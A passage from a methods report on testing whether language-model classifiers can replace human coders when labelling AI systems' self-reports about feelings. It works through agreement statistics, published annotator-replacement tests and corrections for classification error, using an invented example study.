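DeTure writes that an answer calling the question "genuinely uncertain" gets the same denial label as one stating "As an AI, I have no preferences." This appears to conflict with DeTure's half point for hedges and suggests that some hedges received the full point for a denial.

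Answers that ignore the requested format are also harder to judge. In Yeom and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with the reviewers on 81.5% of answers in the requested language, 74.3% of those in another language and 70.2% of those that mixed languages. The mixed answers may also have differed in other ways, such as coming from weaker models. Self-report studies could record similar departures, such as an essay in reply to a yes-or-no question.

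Forbidding hedged answers makes labeling easier, but it changes what researchers measure. When Šekrst asked OLMo 2 whether it was conscious, it denied it in 23 of 25 answers and affirmed it in 2. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it denied it 15 times and affirmed it 9 times.

Most of these types will be rare in a random sample. If 3% of answers are poetic fragments, a sample of 400 contains about 12. For any type common enough to affect the result, researchers can search the full set for more examples and have coders label about 50. They should report agreement on these examples separately from the main figure, because a search finds the obvious cases first.

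### When people disagree about the same texts

The classifier's errors might cluster in hedged answers because those answers are hard for everyone. Nakamura and colleagues make a similar argument about 14 political science tasks. In each task, 13 language models and three human coders used the same codebook to decide whether 100 texts contained a given concept. The coders were the researchers themselves, and they did not train together or discuss difficult cases, so they had no guidance that the models lacked. The researchers also recruited 165 online workers, who each coded 20 texts from one task, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least.

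Models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. In the seven tasks where the coders' alpha was above 0.4, their average was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Online crowd workers agreed with the coders much less than the recent models did, so disagreement among crowd workers may reflect inattention as much as a difficult text.

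The researchers then tested whether people and models had trouble with the same texts. They set one coder aside and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they did not. They compared each model with the coder set aside, and repeated this for all three coders. In the more reliable tasks, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the less reliable tasks, it fell from about 0.81 to 0.65.

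The models also disagreed more with one another on texts where the human coders disagreed. Disagreement among the models was calculated as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that label a text as containing the concept, so it is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split.

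Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume the model is wrong when it disagrees with a human. That is good advice, but their results are also consistent with a lot of model error. Three coders choosing between two labels are either unanimous or split two to one, and the published agreement rates imply that they were unanimous on about 81% of texts in the more reliable tasks. When two coders disagree, the third is always in the majority, so 0.66 is also the rate at which the models matched the majority on split texts. Together with the 0.89, these figures imply that the average model contradicted all three coders on about 7% of the unanimous texts and the majority on 34% of the split ones.

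Because unanimous texts were four times as common as texts on which the coders split, the unanimous texts account for roughly 45% of the cases in which a model departed from the majority. Disagreement among the coders can't explain those errors. The 45% is a rough calculation from averages that include some old and weak models.

Goodall and colleagues found a clearer gap between models and human coders. Their two coders had a kappa of 0.92 on whether people in a ritual sang in synchrony, while the best model had an F1 score of 0.75 on the same feature. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but the coders also tended to overlook features, whereas most models tended to report features that were absent. A current model reading a short self-report would probably do better, because ethnographic prose is long and often obscure, and two of the seven models were very small.

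Some disagreement comes from the codebook, and researchers can fix that. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, coding whether US officials had discussed an adversary's domestic politics during Cold War crises. They added clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models' agreement with the coders reached between 0.54 and 0.64, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

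The coders were relabelling texts they had already seen, under rules they had written themselves, so part of their improvement probably came from familiarity. The models had no memory of the first round, so their improvement is better evidence that the new rules helped. The researchers also randomly assigned online workers to the old or new rules, and those using the new rules coded better.

A hedged answer, such as "I don't know whether I feel anything", can be unambiguous and easy to code. If every coder labels it "hedges" and the classifier labels it "denies", the classifier is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues' argument justifies a classifier's disagreement with the gold label only on answers that careful people also code differently.

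### Telling ambiguity from one-sided error

The coders' labels from before any discussion are the best place to start. Suppose the two coders in the invented study independently agreed on 56 of the 80 hedged answers, and an adjudicator labeled the other 24 as hedges.

| Coders' original labels | Hedged answers | Classifier: denies | Classifier: affirms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 56 | 18 | 4 | 39% |
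| Disagreed | 24 | 6 | 12 | 75% |

The classifier did worse where the coders disagreed, as Nakamura and colleagues would predict. But 22 of its 40 errors were on answers that both coders had labeled as hedges, and it labeled 18 of those 22 as denials. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This bias toward denials was not apparent in the overall counts of 24 false denials and 16 false affirmations, because most of the false affirmations came from answers the coders disagreed on. The prompt therefore has to stop the classifier from treating plain hedges as denials, and the codebook needs a better rule for answers on the border between "hedges" and "affirms".

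To check whether a classifier leans towards one label, the researchers can also take every answer that one coder labelled "hedges" and the other "affirms", whatever the adjudicator decided. A classifier with no lean would choose each label about half the time, and the probability that it would split 20 answers as unevenly as 16 to 4 is about 1%. If the classifier chooses "affirms" for 16 of the 20, none of those labels is clearly wrong, since a careful coder chose the same one. But a classifier that favours "affirms" in close cases will inflate the number of affirmations across 10,000 answers. Nakamura and colleagues propose that researchers report bounds that allow for ambiguous texts.

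For most of the models that Nakamura and colleagues tested, small changes to the prompt altered more labels on texts that the human coders disagreed about. An answer whose label changes with the wording of the prompt is therefore probably near the border between two categories. If both coders called an answer a hedge and the classifier calls it a denial under ten different wordings, the classifier is consistently misreading that answer, and rerunning it won't correct the error.

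Finally, the researchers can revise the rule and have both the coders and the classifier label new answers. If the coders now agree but the classifier still makes the same mistakes, the remaining problem is the classifier.

Without evidence of this kind, a low agreement figure is hard to interpret. In the study of chatbots and psychosis, the panel's kappa was highest (.97) for whether a chatbot had failed to suggest professional help and lowest (.34) for whether it had encouraged or embellished a user's delusion. The researchers suggest that embellishment is too abstract to judge consistently. That is plausible, because a suggestion to see a professional is either there or not. The two human raters had a kappa of .80 across all the criteria, but only their kappa for embellishment would show whether people also found it difficult to judge.

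### Errors that models share

Nakamura and colleagues recommend having several models label the texts and sending coders the ones on which the models disagree. They tested this with five subject specialists, who coded 20 texts from each of two tasks. The specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the texts where the models had agreed most, but only 60% of the time on the texts where the models had agreed least.

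Models can agree with one another and still be wrong. On the texts with the most agreement, any two models gave the same label 98.6% of the time, yet the specialists' labels differed from the models' in about 10% of comparisons. The specialists also differed from one another in about 7% of comparisons, so some of their differences with the models were probably ordinary human error. The sample was also small. A review limited to texts on which the models disagreed would have missed nearly all of the cases where the specialists and models differed.

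Imamovic and colleagues found a bias shared by three models from different developers. Each model identified between 84% and 90% of the sentences that a senior researcher had coded as expressing emotion, but only 16% to 22% of those coded as judging people's behaviour. The models labelled many of the rest as emotion. Because they shared this bias, a majority vote would have repeated the error, and looking for disagreement among the models would not have revealed it. The comparison does, however, depend on one person's coding of a subjective distinction.

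Suppose that in the invented study, a second classifier disagrees with the first on 50 of the 400 answers, and those 50 include 22 of the first classifier's 52 errors. Coders who read only those 50 answers can correct at most 22 errors. Both classifiers made the other 30 errors, so those labels would look confirmed. At the same rate, the full set of 10,000 answers would contain 750 such errors.

Coders could expose the problem by checking a random sample of the answers on which the classifiers agree. In a sample of 100, they would find about nine errors. If they found none, the true error rate among these answers could still be as high as 3%, or about 260 of the 8,750 such answers expected in the full set. Researchers can also search the answers that the classifiers agree are denials for phrases such as "I can't tell" and "something like", which several models may misread in the same way.

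## Deciding whether the classifier can replace human coders

In the invented study, the classifier reaches a kappa of 0.71 with the gold labels. It identifies 90% of the affirmations but misclassifies half of the hedged answers. To decide whether that is good enough, researchers can compare this agreement to a fixed cut-off or to the agreement between human coders, or test statistically what happens when the classifier replaces a coder. This classifier meets one popular cut-off but would probably fail the other two standards, so the decision depends on which standard the researchers choose.

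### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch (1977) call a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They introduced this scale to help them discuss an example in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They did not derive the boundaries from data or from the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. Researchers still use the labels. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a kappa of 0.71 between a classifier and human coders as "substantial".

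Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha began as one team's working policy. In a 1969 study of violence on television, Krippendorff and three colleagues reported results only for variables with a reliability above .80, and drew only tentative conclusions from those between .67 and .80. Krippendorff later recommended these limits in the textbook *Content Analysis*, giving the lower one as .667. They apply to agreement between the people who produce the data, and Krippendorff did not derive them from how much coding errors distort results. Krippendorff's advice in the same textbook to set much stricter limits when lives depend on the conclusion than when the work is exploratory is more useful than the numbers.

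A cut-off doesn't reflect which answers the classifier gets wrong. The table compares the invented study's classifier with a second invented classifier tested on the same 400 answers.

| | Current classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Hedged answers it labels correctly | 40 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Affirmations it labels correctly | 36 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Affirmations it labels "denies" | 0 | 24 |

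The two classifiers have the same kappa, so no cut-off for kappa can separate them. But the rival classifier mislabels most claims of feeling as denials, which makes it unusable for researchers looking for such claims.

Cut-offs can also be too strict. If two careful coders reach an alpha of only 0.54, a minimum of 0.667 requires the classifier to agree with people better than they agree with each other. The cut-offs are more useful for checking the human coders. If the coders' alpha is below 0.667, the researchers should work on the codebook before they judge any classifier against it.

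### Comparing the classifier with people

A human baseline uses the coders' agreement with one another as the target for the classifier, which avoids setting an arbitrary number. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used this baseline to check a classifier of how 14 models respond when a user disputes their answer. One of the classifier's tasks was to decide whether the model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. An expert coded 320 responses, and a second expert independently coded 100 of them. Kappa was 0.52 between the classifier and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts.

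The 0.52 comes from all 320 responses and the 0.54 from only 100 of them, so their similarity doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that the distinctions are hard for everyone. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100, and Alnasser and colleagues report that the classifier matched them on only 44.9% of those, which is 31 responses. Even if it matched the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts disagreed, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100, compared with 69 for the second expert. On the other 220 responses, it must have matched the first expert at least 75% of the time. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the classifier did worse on the shared 100 than on the rest, and worse on them than the second expert did.

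Most of the disagreement seems to be about how far a model had revised its claim. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, keeping or dropping the claim, the classifier matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time. Researchers could therefore use it to measure how often models drop a claim, but not how often they soften one. A self-report study could have the same problem if its classifier recognises affirmations but can't tell hedges from denials.

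Huang and colleagues checked something closer to self-reports, since one of their nine labels records whether a chatbot presents itself as having subjective emotions. For each label, two people coded 20 responses, and the researchers compared three classifiers with both coders.

| Comparison | Emotional expression: agreement | Kappa | All nine labels: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human coders | 85.0% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
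| Claude Opus 4.6 and a coder | 92.5% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and a coder | 77.5% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 and a coder | 77.5% | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Claude Opus 4.6 appears to beat the human baseline on emotional expression, but that baseline was calculated from 20 responses. The coders' kappa was 0.68, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 1, which includes the results for all three classifiers. Both the human baseline and the classifier's score therefore need confidence intervals.

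The same check shows why each label needs its own baseline. The human coders agreed with each other on 90% of the responses they checked for flattery, while the classifiers agreed with them on only 65% to 70%. This gap was not visible in an earlier check of 90 responses that pooled all the labels, where Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.71 with the coders, not far below the 0.76 between the coders.

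### Why an averaged human label is an easier target

Researchers often measure the classifier against a majority or averaged human label and then compare the result with the agreement between two individual coders. This gives the classifier an advantage. Suppose there are two labels, and three coders each pick the right one 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. A classifier that is also right 85% of the time is exactly as good as they are, but its agreement depends on the comparison:

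- It agrees with any one coder on 74.5% of answers, which is also how often two coders agree.
- It agrees with the majority label on about 81%, because the majority is right 94% of the time.

A coder agrees with the majority about 87% of the time, because the coder's own vote helped to decide it. The classifier, at 81%, looks better than a person when compared with 74.5% and worse when compared with 87%.

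Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, warn about this effect in their own results. They measured whether chatbots' replies to distressed users endorsed the users' interpretation of events. On 60 replies, two clinically trained coders had a weighted kappa of 0.40 with each other, while two classifiers reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the average of the coders' scores. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, an equally good third coder would reach about 0.40/√0.70, or 0.48, with that average. Both classifiers still score higher, but this is weak evidence that they are better than a trained person, because the 95% interval for the coders' agreement runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

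For a fair comparison, researchers can measure the classifier against each coder separately on the same answers, or they can leave out one coder and compare both that coder and the classifier with the remaining coders. The Alternative Annotator Test turns the second method into a statistical test.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a five-step test for researchers who want a yes-or-no decision.

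1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 answers.
2. The researchers leave out one coder. For each answer, they calculate the share of the remaining coders whose label the absent coder matched, and the same share for the classifier.
3. They calculate how often the classifier's share was at least as high as the absent coder's, and how often the reverse was true. Ties count for both.
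4. They subtract a margin from the coder's result to allow for the cost of human labour, and use a paired t-test to check whether the classifier's result is higher than what remains.
5. They repeat this for every coder and correct for having run several tests. The classifier passes if it beats at least half of the coders.

Suppose that on 100 answers the classifier is closer to the remaining coders 12 times, the absent coder is closer 15 times, and they tie 73 times. The classifier does at least as well on 85 answers and the absent coder on 88, a difference of 0.03 as a proportion of all answers. With a margin of 0.15, the test statistic is (0.03 − 0.15)/0.052, or −2.3. The p-value is about 0.01, and if the results for the other coders are similar, the classifier beats this one. With a margin of 0.10, the statistic is −1.3 and the p-value is about 0.09, so the classifier does not beat this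 coder.

The margin can therefore decide the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The margin is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money. That reason makes little sense for self-reports, where the saving is small because a coder needs less than two hours for 100 answers. Calderon and colleagues accept other margins if a team can justify them, for example by the consequences of annotation mistakes. For text that bears on welfare, those consequences should be the main justification.

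Ties create a more serious problem when one label is common. Suppose a team merges the labels into "affirms" and "does not affirm", and tests a classifier that labels every answer "does not affirm". The absent coder finds an affirmation in 10 of the 100 answers. The other coders agree with that coder on eight of the ten and with the classifier on two, and the remaining 90 answers are ties. The coder leads by only six points, so with a margin of 0.15 the useless classifier wins (p is about 0.003).

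Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and offer a correction that weights each answer by the inverse of its label's frequency among the remaining coders, so that every label counts equally. If those coders also found 10 affirmations, the absent coder's lead grows from six points to about 39, and the useless classifier fails the test. Most self-report studies will have a dominant label, so they should use the weighted version.

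The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. But results varied widely between questions within a dataset. In one dataset, experts had judged replies to queer teenagers on ten questions. Every model passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed on four other questions, which often required more emotional or contextual understanding. Current models would probably do better, but a self-report study with several questions should still test the classifier on each question separately.

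### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label all the answers, but in larger projects different people often label different answers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test that needs at least three human labels per answer but no record of who gave them.

The researchers use a bootstrap. In each round, they resample the answers, pick three human labels for each one, and make a copy in which the classifier's label replaces one of the three. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both sets of labels and add a margin to the change in alpha from the first set to the second. The classifier passes if this sum is above zero in at least 95% of rounds. The published experiments used 300 rounds.

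The default margin is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), so replacing a coder may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. The researchers chose this value in simulations with three labels per answer. With five labels, the margin shrinks to three-fifths of the default because replacing one label then has less effect on alpha.

| Human alpha | Permitted loss | Lowest alpha of the mixed panel | Approximate lowest alpha between classifier and coder |
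|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.015 | 0.835 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The last column is lower than the one before it because only two of the three pairs of labels in a mixed panel involve the classifier. The third pair comes from the two humans, so the panel's overall agreement reflects only about two-thirds of the loss. A classifier has to do somewhat better than these minimums to allow for sampling error.

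If the coders in the invented study have an alpha of 0.85 with one another and the classifier has an alpha of 0.71 with each of them, the mixed panel's alpha is about 0.76. The loss of 0.09 is six times the test's limit, so the classifier is clearly worse than another coder would be, even though 0.71 is above Krippendorff's lower cut-off.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, for a total of 201 model-dataset pairs. Of these, 71 passed with the default prompt, which told the model to reason step by step, and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. The figure of 95 is probably a little too high, because trying up to five prompts on the same sample gives an unsuitable classifier several chances to pass by luck.

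Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. All 11 models that read text passed on restaurant reviews. On a text dataset called Loneliness, human coders had an alpha of 0.90, but no mixed panel got above 0.61 with the default prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed most often, failed with every prompt on 4 of the 20 datasets. A good result on another kind of text is therefore poor evidence that a model can code self-reports.

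One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the more accurate combinations of model and prompt were the ones that passed. Nine combinations were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but some hedged self-reports may not have a right answer the way pictures of cats and trucks do.

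About 100 items were often enough. In simulations, 88% of the classifiers that were better than the human coders passed with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the worse ones passed. Models that passed with 300 real items needed a median of 111. But this is the number needed to test overall agreement, and a random 100 answers from the invented study would contain only about 10 affirmations.

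### Equivalence tests

The two tests above are non-inferiority tests, in which a classifier fails only if it is too much worse than a person. In an equivalence test, it can also fail by being too much better. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) propose an equivalence test, which they call a "Statistical Turing Test", in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*.

One method replaces each member of a human group with a language model in turn and calculates alpha, a measure of agreement, each time. Two one-sided tests then check whether the average change in alpha falls within a set margin in either direction. The margin comes from the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people, so the model passes only if it changes agreement by no more than could occur between human groups.

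He and his colleagues applied this to GPT-4o mini on two datasets. The model passes only if both one-sided tests have p-values below 0.05, so the table lists the larger p-value.

| Dataset | Human alpha | Alpha with the model | Alpha with random labels | Larger p-value, model | Larger p-value, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.004 | 0.505 |
| Truth of political statements | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.155 | 0.092 |

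The model passed on film ratings and failed on political statements, although it barely changed alpha on either. He and colleagues attribute the failure to small margins and greater variability. The margin for political statements was 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 across repeated runs, so it was very uncertain. Random labels also failed on political statements, but they came closer to passing than the model did. With 43 people in the group, replacing one of them has little effect on alpha, whatever labels the replacement assigns.

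Equivalence is also the wrong standard for most self-report studies. A classifier that applies the codebook more consistently than a typical coder raises alpha, and that increase can make it fail an equivalence test. Omar and colleagues chose non-inferiority partly for this reason.

Testing for equivalence makes sense when the disagreement is the subject, as in a study of how differently people interpret "something in me may work the way interest works in you". A classifier that always picked the most common interpretation would hide that variation. Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of their test for such cases, and also suggest testing groups of coders separately. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with all the human coders pooled, but three of them failed when the researchers used only the labels from Latinx coders. A self-report study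 could run the test once with coders who find AI feelings plausible and once with coders who find them absurd, if it has at least three of each.

### What a pass can hide

A pass means little when the human coders barely agree, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a classifier that labelled at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above. They recommend using their test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. That threshold is high enough to exclude random labels, but it is a very low standard for a published percentage.

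Weak coders also make the test easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that a team could deliberately choose poor coders to make its model look good. A team could also do this by accident. In the study of replies to distressed people, both trained coders agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of untrained raters caught only 18 of them. A classifier could outperform those raters and still miss much of what trained coders would catch. The paper should therefore describe the coders' training and report their agreement alongside the test result.

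No method that uses human labels can detect errors that the coders and the classifier share. If they all treat "something like interest" as a figure of speech, their agreement will be high even if that reading is wrong.

A classifier can also pass while missing every instance of a rare label. Suppose the codebook had a fourth label, for reports of distress, that applied to 1% of answers. A classifier that matched the coders on everything else but missed every report of distress would disagree with each coder on at most one more answer in a hundred. The mixed panel's alpha would fall by about 0.015, which is half of the loss permitted when human alpha is 0.70, so the classifier would pass if the sample were large enough.

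### Criteria for text that bears on welfare

The consequences of a wrong label depend on how people use the results, so a classifier may be good enough for one purpose but not another. The criteria below are this report's proposal, not an established standard.

| Use | Most damaging errors | Minimum evidence | What the classifier may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory counts | Errors that mostly go one way | Two coders and at least 200 random answers, with recall and precision of 50% or more for every label reported | Label all the answers |
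| Comparisons between models | Errors that differ between the models | About 250 coded answers per model, and a difference larger than the errors could produce | Label all the answers |
| Screening for rare reports of distress | Missed reports | No misses among at least 60 known reports, plus a coded random sample of the answers it did not flag | Choose answers for people to read |
| Decisions about how a model is treated | Missed and false reports | At least two people read every answer the decision relies on, and the decision stands under either reading of disputed answers | Find and sort answers |

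**Exploratory counts.** A researcher who wants to know roughly what kinds of answers a model gives can tolerate many errors. Below the 50% minimum for precision and recall, though, the classifier is wrong about most of the answers it gives a label or misses most of the answers that should have it. The invented study's classifier just meets this minimum, with 50% recall on hedged answers. The researchers could publish the counts as a first look, with a clear warning that the count of hedged answers is much too low. They don't need a replacement test because they aren't claiming the classifier is as good as a human coder.

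When the classifier is used to compare models, the size of its errors matters less than whether they are the same for each model. A model's net error is its false affirmations minus its missed ones, as a share of all its answers. The measured difference between two models is the true difference plus the difference in their net errors. In the invented study, the classifier raises the measured share of affirmations from 10% to 13.5%. If it raised both models' shares by 3.5 points, the measured difference between them would still be correct.

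With 250 human-coded answers from each model and errors as frequent as in the invented study, the difference between the classifier's net errors on the two models has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the two estimated net errors are equal, a finding that one model affirms feeling in 10% of answers and the other in 25% is safe. A difference between 10% and 13% could still be due to classifier error, even if the classifier passed AltRA-Test on the pooled answers.

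**Screening for distress.** When people read everything the classifier flags, a false alarm takes about a minute to read, but a person may never see a missed report. If a team considers a missed report 100 times as bad as an unnecessary reading, it should flag any answer with more than a 1% chance of being a report of distress. The team should therefore instruct the classifier to flag an answer when in doubt.

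A classifier that screens answers for human review can be useful even if its precision is very low. Suppose 50 of 10,000 answers report distress, and the classifier flags 480 answers, including 48 of those 50. Only a tenth of the flagged answers report distress, but one person can read all 480 in a working day. It would be a mistake to reject the classifier because of its low kappa.

High recall is harder to prove. If the classifier misses none of 60 known reports, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. If 50 in 10,000 answers contain a report, coders would have to read about 12,000 randomly chosen answers to find 60. The researchers would instead have to search a larger collection or prompt models to write reports, and both methods tend to yield obvious cases. Recall will probably be lower for an understated complaint inside a long answer, so the researchers also need to code a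 random sample of the answers the classifier did not flag.

A developer might use self-reports to decide how to treat a model, such as whether to let it end abusive conversations or whether to change a training method that seems to upset it. A classifier that misses a report could leave a real harm in place, while one that detects a report where there is none could lead the developer to restrict users or retrain the model over a complaint it never made. Nobody knows how likely a report is to reflect anything the model feels, so it is hard to say which error is worse, and a team can't settle the question by choosing a threshold for kappa.

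Such a decision should never rest on the classifier alone, however closely it agrees with human coders. The classifier can search 10,000 answers for the few hundred that matter, but people need to read those answers in full, along with their prompts. If the decision depends on how they interpret a few disputed sentences, the developer should treat the evidence as inconclusive and collect more.

### Letting the classifier handle only the denials

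Researchers can also use the classifier for the labels it assigns accurately and have people code the rest. In the invented study, they could accept the 7,400 answers the classifier labelled "denies" and have people read the other 2,600. At a minute each, that would take one coder about 43 hours, compared with 167 for the full set.

Having human coders read every answer the classifier labels "affirms" would correct most of its false affirmations, which are its most visible problem. About a third of the answers with that label do not affirm feeling, which would be about 450 of the 1,350 in the full set. The coders would also find the affirmations that the classifier had labelled "hedges".

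Some of the accepted denials could still be affirmations. The test set contained 296 answers labelled "denies", and the coders found no affirmations among them. When a random sample of n answers contains no cases, the 95% upper limit for the true rate is approximately 3/n. For 296 answers, that limit is about 1%, so up to 75 of the 7,400 accepted denials could be missed affirmations. The coders would find about 1,000 affirmations in the remaining answers, so even with 75 missed, the combined procedure would find about 93% of all affirmations.

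Partial replacement would undercount hedged answers, because 24 of the 296 answers that the classifier labeled as denials were hedges. At that rate, about 600 of the 7,400 accepted denials are hedges, with a 95% interval from roughly 410 to 870. The coders would find around 1,400 hedges among the answers they read, so the study would report 14% when the true figure is about 20%. Partial replacement therefore works for the claim that 10% of answers affirm feeling, but not for a claim about how often models express uncertainty. To support the second claim, people would also have to read the denials, or at least those that contain phrases like "I can't tell".

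The limit of 75 missed affirmations applies to the whole set. If all 75 came from one system, they would make up 7.5% of its 1,000 answers, enough to change its place in a ranking. The limit is also too high to be useful for rare reports of distress. If a study had 50 such reports, the classifier could label all of them as denials, and a sample of 296 accepted denials could still include none of them.

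Coding more of the denials lowers the upper limit. If the coders read 1,200 and found no affirmations, the limit would fall to 0.25%, or about 18 answers. This would take 20 hours, and the total coding time would still be well under half the time needed to code everything. If they found one affirmation in the original 296, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or about 120 answers.

The coders should label these denials blind, in the same shuffled batch as the 2,600 other answers, so that they don't expect every answer to be a hedge or an affirmation.

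## Correcting a study's results for classification errors

The classifier in the invented study labels 1,350 of the 10,000 answers "affirms", while coders would give that label to about 1,000. The researchers can use the gold set to estimate the excess and subtract it before they publish a percentage. Comparisons between groups are harder to correct, because the excess may differ by group.

### How uneven errors create a finding

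Suppose the researchers ask AI systems about feeling in two ways and collect 5,000 answers to each. One version is the plain question, and the other adds a passage on how little anyone knows about machine minds. The added passage makes the systems hedge much more, but they are no more likely to say they have feelings.

| | Plain question | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Coders: denies | 80% | 30% |
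| Coders: hedges | 10% | 60% |
| Coders: affirms | 10% | 10% |
| Classifier: affirms | 11.6% | 21.2% |

The last row follows from the classifier's results on the test set, where it gave the label "affirms" to 90% of the affirmations, 20% of the hedges and 0.7% of the denials:

- Plain question: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.007 = 0.116
- With the passage: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.007 = 0.212

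The passage seems to almost double the share of answers that affirm feeling. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 11 percentage points, so the result would look like strong evidence. But the estimate is wrong, and collecting more answers would narrow the interval without correcting it.

A high overall kappa doesn't rule this out, because kappa pools the conditions and doesn't reflect how the errors are divided between them. A much better classifier could make no errors on the plain question and wrongly label 4% of the answers to the other version "affirms". Its kappa for "affirms" against everything else would be 0.90, but its measured rates would be 10% for the plain question and 14% for the other version, when the true rate is 10% for both.

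Something similar happened in a real experiment by Crayton (2026). *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and used an automatic scorer to check whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer had an overall F1 of 0.916. It found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the follow-up prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. A separate language model rated the same answers and found a difference of only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, and a second rater also found 2.3. Both raters were language models and could be wrong too, so the experiment shows only that the scorer's disagreement with them differed between the two prompts.

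*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often classification errors change a study's conclusions. It repeated 37 annotation tasks from social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses with both human and model labels. Even the best models' labels led to a different conclusion than the human labels about 31% of the time. In one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still gave the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. The 31% includes results that fell just on the other side of the significance threshold. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o, so a current model would probably do better. But high agreement among the human coders did not predict fewer wrong conclusions, and passing the Alternative Annotator Test did not guarantee correct ones.

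### Why each condition needs its own gold labels

The obvious remedy is to apply the error rates from the test set to both conditions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that epidemiologists have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the terms of the invented study, the corrected share is

(reported share − false-affirmation rate) / (recall − false-affirmation rate).

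The classifier labeled 18 of the 360 non-affirming answers "affirms", a false-affirmation rate of 5%. For the full set, the formula gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is correct. For the two conditions, it gives 7.7% and 19.1%, which increases the false difference between them from 9.6 points to 11.3.

The formula fails because the false-affirmation rate is about 3% for the plain question and 14% with the passage, where far more of the non-affirming answers are hedges, rather than 5% in both conditions. Dividing by 0.85 then magnifies the mismatch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can become when the divisor is small. Two judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. The divisors for the first and second models were 0.18 and 0.53 with one judge, and 0.09 and 0.38 with the other. In this comparison,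 applying one model's error rates to both models produced a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was actually positive.

The researchers could fix this example by correcting with all three labels at once, because the classifier labels hedges the same way in both conditions. That is unlikely to hold for real hedges. A passage about machine minds might produce long philosophical hedges that the classifier labels differently from a plain "I can't tell". The researchers would need gold labels from both conditions to find out, and could then use them to correct each condition separately.

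### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that doesn't require separate estimates of recall and the false-affirmation rate. It has three steps:

1. The classifier labels all 10,000 answers and puts 13.5% of them in "affirms".
2. The researchers compare its labels with the coders' on the 400 random gold answers. It wrongly added 18 affirmations and missed 4, so its count is too high by 14 in 400, or 3.5 points.
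3. They subtract the 3.5 points from 13.5% and get 10.0%.

The classifier's labels show whether the random gold sample was typical of the full set. Here the corrected figure matches the 10.0% of the 400 gold answers that coders labelled "affirms", but only because the classifier's share of affirmations happened to be 13.5% in both sets. If that share had been 15% in the full set, the corrected figure would be 11.5%, because the gold set would have contained too few apparent affirmations.

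That extra information narrows the interval. The variance of the corrected share is

(variance of the errors) / 400 + (variance of the classifier's labels) / 10,000,

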